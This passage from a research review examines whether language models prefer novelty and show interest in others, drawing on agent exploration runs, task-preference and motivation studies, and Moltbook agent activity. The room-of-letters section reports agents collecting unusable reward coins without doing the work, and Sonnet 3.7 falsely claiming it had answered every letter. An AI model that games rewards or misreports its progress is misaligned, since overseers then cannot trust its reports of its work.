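| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one of the project runs, o3 started with ant colonies, which find good routes because ants follow each other's scent trails. Programmers already use algorithms based on this behaviour. o3 considered how these algorithms fail and proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote out a new algorithm, analysed a toy version with two routes, and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs.

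A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote a description of its own purpose and nature, then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it began by rereading its description of itself. It called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery", and for its next test it predicted only the type of action it would take.

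A Claude Opus 4.1 agent spent its run examining its own nature. It began with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied the question to itself. It then moved on to Conway's Game of Life (a simple simulation that produces complex patterns), Gödel's theorems, a theory of consciousness and chaos theory. When the operator questioned the link to Gödel, the agent admitted a tendency toward "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections".

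The Opus agent covered far more subjects than the o3 agent, which stayed with ants and their trails. But the Opus agent used each subject to ask much the same question about itself, so whether it seems to prefer novelty depends on whether we count subjects or questions.

### The prompt and the operator

Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it to "proactively choose what to explore" and ended with "Enjoy!" An agent that explored was partly following instructions. The prompt also explained that the agent existed in cycles and had lasting memories, which gave it material for self-reflection before it had chosen a subject. All 18 runs used this prompt, so they can't show what the models would have done with a plainer one.

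The agents also had little to explore. They had no web access or files, so they could draw only on what the model already knew, their own notes and the operator's replies.

The operator's replies seem to have influenced at least one run. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent can look into anything it likes. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Claude Opus 4.1 sent 7.7 and Gemini 5.3, while the other three models sent between 0.7 and 2.3. The three models that wrote most often were also the only ones that focused on themselves in every run. The operator may have encouraged this focus, or agents occupied with themselves may have had more to ask.

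Szeider describes GPT-5, o3 and Opus as deterministic because each followed one pattern in all three runs. Three runs are too few to establish that, since a model that builds projects 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about 34% of the time. Every model also ran at a temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 ran at 0 and still showed all three patterns.

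### Free time with a web browser

Models behave differently when they have more to explore. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, to each write 20 essays on anything they wanted. Separately, they told each model that it had "some free time" and gave it a terminal, web search and up to ten turns.

The essays were very similar. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28). When the models had tools, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run the Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The introspection in Szeider's Opus runs may therefore be partly due to Opus having nothing else to do, although those runs used an earlier version.

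Reading astronomy news is curiosity-like behaviour, because nobody had asked for the information and it could not bring the model any reward. But the model gave up nothing by reading it, since the turns had no other use. A prompt that offers free time and a web browser also suggests browsing.

More capable models covered more distinct topics per session (a correlation of .56 with a standard index of capability). They also took more turns (.66) and made more tool calls (.65), so they had more chances to change topic. Topics per turn would be a fairer measure of how readily a model changes topic.

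### Conversations between copies of a model

Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, the conversation tended to turn to the topic of consciousness and then to spiritual language. It called the end point a "spiritual bliss attractor state". Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, cite this as a known example of a "conversational attractor", a topic that a model keeps returning to without guidance or even when told to do something else.

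A conversation can end up at an attractor even if the model leans only slightly towards it. Suppose that each turn has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of moving the conversation on to spiritual matters, and that it never leaves them. After 30 turns, 96% of conversations will be about spiritual matters. Each copy also responds to the other's words, so each reinforces the other's leanings.

It is unclear whether the newest models do the same. Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the *System Card* (2026), has a long chapter on welfare but no section on conversations between copies of the model. Conversations that settle on one theme are also poor evidence that models prefer new ones.

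### Ratings of motivation

When a model is free to do anything, it's hard to know what it has turned down, but a choice between two tasks makes this clear. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks, on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions, the models saw two of the tasks and had to choose one to do. The researchers recorded the choice and stopped the model before it began.

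The ratings were fairly steady. When a model rated the same tasks twice, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of .88. Four of the models changed their ratings by about 5 points on average, and Llama changed its ratings by about 16.

Higher motivation ratings also went with better answers. GPT-4o graded the answers on seven qualities, such as completeness and effort, and the average grade correlated with the motivation ratings at .33 to .41, depending on how and when the researchers asked for the ratings. The ratings therefore account for about 11 to 17% of the variation in grades. The highest correlation comes from ratings the model gave after seeing its own answer, so it may partly reflect how well the answer had turned out.

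The link between the model's ratings and its choices is the most interesting result, because the model could not see its earlier ratings when choosing. When it picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

Nahum and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which turns ratings into a probability of choice. They don't state exactly what the predictor was, but their description implies that it was the difference between the two ratings. If equal ratings mean even odds, the formula is

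probability of choosing a task = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is how many points higher the model rated that task than the other, and β is how much each point matters. For GPT-4o, β is 0.111. With a 12-point difference, β × d is 1.33, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.26), or 79%. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Average gap between chosen and unchosen | β | Chance of choosing a task rated 12 points higher | Chosen task had the higher rating |
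|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 8.2 | 0.127 | 82% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 0.111 | 79% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 | 0.042 | 62% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 0.034 | 60% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 0.020 | 56% | 59.9% |

For Llama, then, a 12-point difference is barely better than chance. The last column looks odd next to the one before it, especially for GPT-4o Mini. That model probably often gave both tasks the same rating, so neither was rated higher.

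### Dislike of sameness, or a judgement of feasibility?

Repetitive tasks got some of the lowest ratings. When asked about counting from one to a billion, one model's response described it as "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature" of the task. This sounds like boredom, which would be a reason to seek something new.

But no chatbot can count to a billion in a single answer, and the researchers cut answers off at 1,000 tokens. Their "repetitive or exhaustive" category therefore combines dull tasks with impossible ones. The models' explanations for their lowest ratings include words such as "tedious" and "repetitive", as well as "capable", "physical" and "illegal".

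Feasibility could also explain part of the link between ratings and choices. The 1,305 tasks include 169 that require a body and 70 that a model should refuse. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 18% of the total, and about 30% of random pairs contain exactly one of them. A model that rates such a task low and then picks the other one is consistent, but both responses may only reflect that it can't or shouldn't do the task. Repeating the analysis without those pairs would show how much of the 12-point gap remains.

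Another experiment in the study shows that expected failure does affect choices. The researchers attached a message to one task in each pair, saying the task was "likely too difficult for you" and that effort would make no difference. Models picked that task 12.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% without the message. Llama picked it 0.7% of the time.

The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, so feasibility can't be the whole explanation. People in a companion survey expected this task to motivate humans but not language models. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated .47 with what people thought would motivate a human. So a low rating for a dull task might also be a learned description of how people feel about dull tasks.

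### More of the same

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave models only feasible tasks. Each model chose between a short version of a task and a version twice as long, then had to complete the one it chose. The tasks were either tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) or creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For most tasks, the short version ranged from 5 to 80 items.

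Their measure of tedium aversion is

Δ = average chance of choosing the short tedious version − average chance of choosing the short creative version

with each average taken over the range of lengths. Subtracting the creative tasks removes any general preference for brevity. A model that picks the short version in 80% of tedious cases and 50% of creative ones has a Δ of 0.3 (again with invented numbers).

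Most models were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, and Δ rose with capability. The correlation was .83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and .58 among nine that don't, though the .58 could be chance with so few models.

This is better evidence that the model dislikes repetition than a low rating for counting to a billion, because the model could do either version. But a tendency to avoid mistakes could also explain it. Temperature conversions have right answers, unlike metaphors, so a longer list of them gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each conversion right 99% of the time will complete 80 without a mistake 45% of the time, but 160 only 20% of the time. A model trained to avoid mistakes would then prefer short lists of conversions and not mind long lists of metaphors, whether or not it disliked repetition.

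To separate the two explanations, researchers could let the model choose between 60 temperature conversions and a mixed list of 20 conversions, 20 Roman numerals and 20 short sorting problems. If the lists were equally long and the model were equally likely to make errors on each, a preference for the mixed list would suggest a dislike of repetition.

### A taste for the usual subjects

Another part of *AI Revealed Preferences* offers evidence against a preference for novelty. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that would lead to answers similar to what models had written when free to write anything. They mixed 20 of these "leisure" questions with 180 real questions from Quora, which covered nine types such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Each model then chose between pairs of questions from different types and answered its choice.

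Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often. The gap between a model's top-ranked and bottom-ranked question types was usually more than 600 Elo points, which means it would choose the top type over the bottom one at least about 97% of the time. The models picked questions that let them write the kind of text they already tend to write.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Llama wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions. They told Llama to imitate the casual style of real Quora users, but its phrasing may still have appealed to other models. Repeating the comparison with leisure questions written by people would be a useful check.

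### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung tested whether Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 act on the interests they state. They first asked each model 100 times what it would most like to talk about if it could choose anything. Consciousness came up 80 times for Sonnet 4 and 74 times for Opus 4, while Sonnet 3.7 most often named AI (78 times).

Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters from imaginary users. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks such as making lists, and one had criticism of the model. The model toured all four rooms and saw the opening of every letter before it began to choose. It answered every letter it read.

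In some sessions, after the fourth letter, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter, the coding and repetitive rooms 10, and the critical room 2. In others, entering a room earned coins, 20 for the critical room and 2 for the favourite. The table shows the average number of letters read per session, over ten sessions each.

| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
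|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free choice | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, favourite costs most | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, criticism pays most | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free choice | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, favourite costs most | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism pays most | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7, free choice | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
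| Sonnet 3.7, favourite costs most | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7, criticism pays most | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

(The 2.6 for Sonnet 3.7 follows from Tagliabue and Dung's figure of 26% for the favourite room's share of letters.)

When free to choose, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly preferred the topics they had named, and Sonnet 3.7 had no preference. When the favourite room became expensive, Opus 4 read more letters there but also more in every other room, and the favourite's share fell from 43% to 36%. For Sonnet 4, the share fell from 56% to 28%, close to the 25% that random choice would give.

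The coins make these changes hard to interpret, since the agents could spend them only on entering rooms. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 did not understand that one entry fee let it read as many letters in a room as it liked. Some agents went in and out of the critical room to collect coins without reading anything, so a number called a reward evidently attracts models even when it has no use.

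None of the models avoided repetitive tasks when they could choose freely. Opus 4 read as many letters with repetitive tasks as letters with coding problems, and Sonnet 3.7 read slightly more of the repetitive ones than of any other kind. This fits poorly with a general dislike of tedium, though answering two or three such letters is much less tedious than converting 160 temperatures.

The experiment can't show whether the models liked new things. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 kept returning to their usual subjects, but every letter in those rooms was new to them, so their choice of room could reflect a taste for the familiar, a taste for the new, or both.

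The agents also stopped reading early. Sonnet 3.7 usually stalled after five to seven minutes, claiming that it had answered all the letters when most of the 80 remained. Sonnet 4 often fell into what Tagliabue and Dung call a "bliss loop", in which it stopped reading and wrote diary entries about its own reflections. The scaffold gave the agents the total number of letters only at the start, and they could lose this number as their history grew. When the researchers included the total in the prompt, Sonnet 3.7 explored more, but it seemed to treat the number as an instruction to read every letter.

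### Anthropic's tests of task preferences

Anthropic reports task preferences in the system cards it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that part of the card. The strongest predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model with a significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave the model to explore on its own.

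Later models seem similar. *Fable and Mythos*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Mythos 5 had the strongest preference of any model tested for difficult, generative and beneficial tasks, and implies that Claude Opus 4.8 had not shown this pattern. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 rates the model's welfare as broadly similar to that of earlier models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found few surprises in the November model's welfare assessment.

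A model's preference for difficult, open-ended work may reflect curiosity, since difficult tasks are often unfamiliar, but it could just as well come from training on difficult tasks, which developers use heavily because they improve the model. Mythos 5.1's interview answers often include the caveat that they may be positive only because of training, and its choices between tasks could have the same source.

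Anthropic's tests could reveal more about whether models prefer novelty with little extra work. According to Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 cover five qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency) but not familiarity. If raters scored each of the 3,600 tasks for how unusual it was, researchers could check whether models favour the more unusual of two tasks that are equally difficult and equally helpful.

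### What a test of novelty preference requires

Novelty preference means choosing the unfamiliar option when the options are otherwise equal. None of the experiments in this section offered that choice. The closest test in research on models is the submarine game, but it uses a window with unknown contents, which tests a liking for uncertainty as much as for novelty.

Varied output across conversations doesn't show that a model prefers novelty. A model that writes about fungi in one conversation and lighthouses in the next has no memory of the fungi, so the difference comes from random sampling. Similarly, the 336 contemplative essays don't show that models dislike novelty, because each model wrote its essays in separate sessions and had no access to its earlier ones. A test of novelty preference has to offer the choice in the same context as the familiar option, after the model has met it.

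One of Nahum and colleagues' measures comes close to testing whether repetition bores a model. After finishing a task, the model rated its motivation to do a similar one. If repetition bored it, this rating should be lower than the one it gave before starting. They report that the two sets of ratings correlate at .71, but a correlation doesn't show whether ratings dropped. If the rating for every task fell by 20 points, the correlation would be the same. Comparing the average ratings before and after would show whether motivation fell, at least for a single repetition.

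A direct test of whether models prefer what is new could use two invented games with the same rules and payoffs but different names and scenery. The model would play one game ten times, learn that the other has the same payoffs, and choose which to play next. Half the runs would start with one game and half with the other, in case a model prefers one of the settings. The order of the options would also have to vary, because in one of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1.

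A model choosing at random would pick the new game half the time, and noise can only move the rate towards one half. A model that picks the new game 65% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it about 58% of the time at 2 and 78% at 0.5. A rate well above one half would therefore be hard to attribute to noise, unlike variety in free writing. A rate below one half would be harder to interpret, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and ten rounds of one game make an eleventh more likely.

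A model might also choose the new game because it assumes that the experimenter wants to see something different. Gradually lowering the new game's payoff would show how much reward the model gives up to play it. Experimenters have used this method to measure how much reward animals give up for advance information. The payoff would have to be something the model has been shown to work for, such as steps left to finish a task, because coins with no use can distort its choices without measuring how much it values each option.

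## Do models show interest in the people and agents they talk to?

Language models ask people many questions. In three large collections of conversations, about a quarter of those questions probed reasons, assumptions or alternatives. On a social network built for AI agents, the agents mostly made statements and rarely answered one another. Neither result shows that models seek information about others for its own sake, because a model might ask the same questions out of a wish for approval or because it was trained to keep users talking.

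### What a question is for

Counting questions is a poor way to measure interest because "Would you like me to continue?" counts as much as "What assumption are you making here?", even though the first only keeps the chat going. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, therefore sorted questions by their function in a conversation.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
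| Curiosity-oriented | Information gap | "What problem does it solve?" |
| | Causal | "Why did this happen?" |
| | Exploratory | "What else might explain this?" |
| | Reflective | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" |
| | Counterfactual | "What if the context changed?" |
| Not curiosity-oriented | Request for context | "What topic should this be about?" |
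| | Clarification | "What do you mean by X?" |
| | Task management | "What format should I use?" |
| | Keeping the user engaged | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | "Can you share personal details?" |
| | Leading | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

These categories sort questions by what they invite the user to do, not by what information the model lacks. A tutor who asks "What assumptions are you making?" may already know the answer and want the student to find it, while someone who asks "What format should I use?" doesn't know. A model that asks many curiosity-oriented questions may therefore be asking them as a tutor would, rather than out of interest in the answers.

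Borah and colleagues applied the scheme to four public collections of conversations. A program picked out possible questions, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then judged each one using the user's previous message and the full reply. It rejected about a quarter of them, including quiz items and lines of dialogue in stories, because they weren't addressed to the user.

| Collection | Questions to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share of questions to the user | Share of all possible questions |
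|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 38.7% | 26.2% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| LMSYS | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21.2% | 16.8% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 28.8% | 22.0% |

The paper reports that 17 to 28% of all questions were curiosity-oriented. Calculated from its counts, the share is 17 to 26% if the rejected text is included in the total and 21 to 39% if it is excluded. The second range is the better measure because rejected text such as quiz items isn't a question to the user. Neither range measures how often a model asks questions.

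People wrote the assistant replies in OASST1, so that row describes human behaviour. Their figure of 28.1% falls within the range for models, although the users and topics differed.

Three people checked 260 of the judge's decisions and agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

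Here κ was .82, which implies chance agreement of about 56%. On the 20 examples that all three people labelled, they agreed with one another only 80% of the time, so the boundary is not obvious to people either. In one of the paper's examples, from a discussion of consciousness, the judge labelled an assistant's question, "How, then, did redness come to exist?", as curiosity-oriented. That label looks doubtful, because it reads like a rhetorical question that the writer was about to answer.

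The share of questions that were curiosity-oriented varied widely between models. Excluding unclear and problematic cases, it was 54% for GPT-4, 48% for Claude 2, 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. These models had different users, so the figures are not a fair ranking. The share was higher when the user was already probing. In WildChat, it was 69.5% after a user had made an argument and about 57% after a "why" or "how" question.

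All the models named in these logs are several generations old. The study's only newer evidence is a trial of gpt-5-mini on 80 messages where a question might have helped. The model asked a curiosity-oriented question in 52.5% of replies when told to ask questions if needed, and in 1.2% when told to answer directly. Rates measured in ordinary conversations may therefore depend heavily on the instructions a model has received.

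### What users write next

Borah and colleagues also examined whether users become more curious after a model asks a curiosity-oriented question. They paired each such question with another kind of question, asked by a model from the same family on the same broad topic. From the questions that met those criteria, they chose the closest match on seven features, including the length of the user's previous message, the length of the model's reply and how far the conversation had progressed. They then compared the users' next messages.

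The judge found curiosity more often after the curiosity-oriented questions, by 12.1 percentage points in WildChat, 9.5 in LMSYS and 13.7 in ShareGPT. In OASST1 the difference was only 1.5 points. Users in the first three collections also wrote slightly longer messages, but they were not consistently more likely to ask a question.

This comparison can't show that the model's question caused the change. Suppose that inquisitive users write a curious next message 50% of the time and hurried users 10% of the time, whatever the model asks. If 60% of the users who got a curiosity-oriented question were inquisitive, and 35% of the others were, the two groups would write curious messages 34% and 24% of the time, a gap of 10 points even though the question had no effect.

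Matching, which is meant to remove such differences, left large ones in place. In LMSYS, users who got curiosity-oriented questions had already been writing messages about half a standard deviation longer. In WildChat, the replies containing those questions were 0.8 standard deviations longer. Borah and colleagues adjusted for these features in a further analysis, but they couldn't adjust for interest that the features didn't capture. The association was also strongest among users whose previous message had shown the most reasoning, which fits the idea that the users were already curious.

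Borah and colleagues also followed a separate sample of conversations for five user messages. After curiosity-oriented questions, users showed slightly less curiosity in the first three messages, about the same in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth. They suggest that the effect may emerge late, but all these differences could be due to chance. The first message should have shown the same increase as in the main comparison, but it didn't. They used a different judge and a broader definition of curiosity for this sample, so the main result may depend on those choices.

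### When people want to be asked

To find out when such questions help, Borah and colleagues showed 50 people in the United States messages from real users, each with three replies: a direct answer, a curiosity-oriented question, and a question that wasn't curiosity-oriented. For a user who feared regretting a change of career, the curiosity-oriented question was about which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up and what the user hoped a new career would make possible.

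People most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but they more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them curious or keep them talking. Reflective and exploratory questions did best, and causal ones did worst. People welcomed questions most when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research, and least when the user wanted an explanation.

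The researchers counted a question as useful if it awakened curiosity, was acceptable to ask, and was not a burden. Of 93 questions, the raters judged 18 useful and 39 not useful, with no clear verdict on the other 36. Eighteen is low, given that the researchers thought a question might help for most of the messages.

The design may have made questions look less welcome than they are. People had to choose between an answer and a question, but a real reply can answer and then ask a question. The direct answer also always came first. The survey's wording may have had the opposite effect. It asked which reply would make people "more curious or more likely to continue", so someone who felt obliged to respond to a question could choose it without being curious.

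### Questions written for eighteen countries

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) used a method called CUEST to compare questions written by people with questions written by models. The human questions came from Yahoo! Answers, a former website where people posted questions for others to answer, and covered 18 countries and 16 topics. The researchers told six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Llama 3, to imagine being from each country and write questions on the same topics.

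On family and relationships, a person in Argentina asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" Llama 3 8B, writing as an Argentine, produced "How to balance individual freedom with family responsibilities?" The model's question sounds more like an essay title and less like someone with a problem.

The scores show a similar contrast. Models' questions were more open-ended, while people's were more ambiguous and linked their ideas more closely. People's scores also varied more from country to country, with a standard deviation of 0.0785 compared with 0.029 for the models, so their variance was about seven times as large. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, was the furthest from people in style, and Llama 3 8B was the closest.

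Models came closest to people in Western countries and were furthest from people in East Asia. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea take this as evidence of a Western bias, but translation may explain part of the difference. The models wrote in English, while people's questions in other languages were put through Google Translate, which can make a clear question ambiguous. One French question came out as "Does the multiplication of the arts give a culture nectar?"

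The researchers also compared which topics interested people and models, by counting the questions people had posted on each topic and asking the models to rank the topics. The two rankings were at most weakly correlated, from −.29 for GPT-4o to .17 for Llama 3 8B. People seemed to favour arts and humanities, beauty and style, and business and finance. Those topics also come first alphabetically, so the ranking may partly reflect how the archive was collected. The number of questions on a topic also depends on how often people need help with it, as well as how interesting they find it.

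CUEST measures how well models imitate the questions of curious people. The people on Yahoo! Answers were usually waiting for a reply, whereas the models were told to write a certain number of questions and would get no answers.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a website that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post and comment much as people do on Reddit. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a scaffold that prompts them at intervals to read the site and respond. The agents have no user to help there, so their questions might seem a better sign of interest in others than the questions models ask users.

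Few posts on Moltbook were questions. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed 231,080 posts from the first three weeks and counted a post as a question if its title contained a question mark. By this measure, the share of questions fell from 10.2% to 9.3% over the period. People checked a sample and found that 94% of the flagged posts were questions and that the rule caught 87% of all questions. The true share at the start was therefore about 11% (10.2 × 0.94/0.87).

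Chen and colleagues contrast this with human learning communities, which depend on people asking for help, but they don't give a comparable percentage for people. They also didn't count questions in comments, where one agent would be most likely to ask another about itself. Their count would include a post titled "Is memory identity?" but not a comment asking the poster "What happened next?"

Agents rarely talk back and forth in the comments. Only about 7% of comments replied to another comment rather than to the original post, compared with 30 to 50% on Reddit. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also compared the two sites and found far more two-way exchange on Reddit.

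Estimates of how often agents on Moltbook return attention differ widely. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered Moltbook's first three and a half days and linked one agent to another if the first had replied to the second. About 20% of these links ran both ways. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered two weeks and reported a rate of 1.09%.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the two studies count replies. If agent A comments on B's post and B answers the comment, Holtz's network has a link in each direction. Li's network includes only comments on posts, so B would have to comment on one of A's posts to create a link back. Agents almost never did this, which is closer to social curiosity than the common courtesy of answering a comment on their own post. Li also found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from new posts in the feed and only 0.8%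 from direct mentions, so the agents mostly responded to what they were shown and seldom sought out a particular agent.

The scaffold explains much of this behaviour. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) inspected the text that OpenClaw gives a typical agent. Each time the agent runs, it fetches instructions from Moltbook, including "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments". An agent that compliments a stranger's post may just be following these instructions.

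The agent also loses the posts and comments it has read when the session ends, unless it deliberately saves them. An agent that asked another a question in the morning may have no record of it by the afternoon, so it can't come back for the answer. The shallow conversations on Moltbook are therefore weak evidence that agents lack interest in one another. The friendly comments are also weak evidence of interest.

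The agents' writing about themselves has the same problem. One agent asked, "Am I ACTUALLY finding it fascinating?" and added that it couldn't tell. Dube and colleagues point out that the standard identity file includes an instruction to have opinions and the line "You're becoming someone."

### How much of it people prompted

People can also tell an agent what to post, and Li tried to estimate how often they did. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, but people step in at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. If an agent posts every four hours, the coefficient is 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours but the coefficient is about 1.3.

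Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The rest were in between. None of six widely reported episodes, including a crustacean religion and talk of a secret language, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent may wake every four hours but post only when something in the feed prompts it to. If it posts at random on one waking in four, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − 1/4, or 0.87, and Li's method would not count it as autonomous.

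Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits people restarting their agents by hand. But Li writes that the regular agents resumed before the human operators did, which contradicts this explanation. A security flaw had also let people post as any agent, so people may have written some of the posts attributed to agents.

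Owners can shape an agent without dictating its posts. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June and surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts stood out from other agents' posts. Fifty of them had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week.

Lai and colleagues also measured how varied each agent's posts were, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In a typical week, a single Reddit user's posts averaged 0.79 and a single agent's averaged 0.49. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, whereas it might be expected to rise if they took an interest in what others wrote.

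Some agents did keep producing varied posts, and their owners tended to value originality and supply new material. One owner, who had talked with his agent at length about books and culture, said, "I gave my agent a library card." The study can't show that the owners caused the variety. Still, when an agent on Moltbook seems to have wide interests, at least some of them may come from its owner.

### Three reasons for the same question

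If a user mentions having left a job and the model asks, "What made you leave?", the question is curiosity-oriented whatever led the model to ask it. The model may be seeking the answer. It may be seeking approval or contact, as people do when they ask a colleague about the weekend without caring much about the reply. Or training may have taught it to end its replies with something that keeps the user talking.

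None of the studies so far distinguishes between these explanations. In the test where models chatted with a stranger, they had to guess the stranger's personality, which gave them a practical reason to ask questions. Borah and colleagues warn developers not to use their work simply to make conversations longer, but a company that rewarded longer conversations could easily produce more of the questions these researchers count.

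Changing the situation around the question would help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts, assuming that the answer is irrelevant to the model's task and that the user is happy for the model to have it.

| Change | Seeking the answer | Seeking approval or contact | Trained to keep the user engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has already explained why they left | Doesn't ask | Asks something else | Asks something else |
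| The answer is in a file that the model can read unobserved | Reads the file | Ignores the file and asks | Ignores the file and asks |
| The user dislikes questions | Reads the file | Stops asking | Keeps asking |
| The user is satisfied and says goodbye | Reads the file | Says goodbye | Asks one more question |

The file is the most useful of these tests because the model can get information by reading it, without any contact. Reading it resembles the covert social curiosity in Kashdan and colleagues' questionnaire. Researchers would need to compare this file with an equally accessible one about something dull, in case the model reads every file it finds.

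Contact is harder to separate from engagement, since a model seeking company would also be slow to say goodbye. Unlike engagement, though, contact should depend on who the other party is. Researchers could test this by giving agents a reliable memory, removing the instructions to be sociable, and seeing whether they return to particular partners when strangers are just as easy to reach. Approval-seeking should depend on feedback, but there is little sign of that on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback from other agents did not change how an agent behaved, though agents that forget their feedback could hardly respond to it.

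Developers could test the engagement explanation by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, with raters rewarding closing questions from one copy and ignoring them from the other. If only the first copy kept asking, and it asked just as often when it already had the answer, the reward would be the likely cause. But training might also teach a model to seek answers, so finding that a question came from training would not by itself rule out an interest in the reply.

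A stricter test would require giving something up to get the information, as in the experiment with chimpanzees and seeds. For example, an agent with few steps left to finish a task could be allowed to use one to find out how a person's job interview went, even though the answer would not help with the task. If the agent reliably did so, but did not use a step to learn equally useless facts about a printer, that would be better evidence of social curiosity than any number of questions in a chat.

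## Can prompting or training make a model more curious?

Prompts and training can both make a model ask more questions or try less familiar approaches, and in several experiments its test scores also rose. It is still unclear whether either gives a model a lasting tendency to seek information, because researchers have mostly measured test scores.

### Curiosity as a design aim

Anthropic wants its Claude models to be curious. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for them, the company hopes for "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas across every domain" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). On a separate page about character training, Anthropic lists curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits it wants Claude to develop. It regards this work as more than product design because a model's traits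 affect how it reacts to new and difficult situations.

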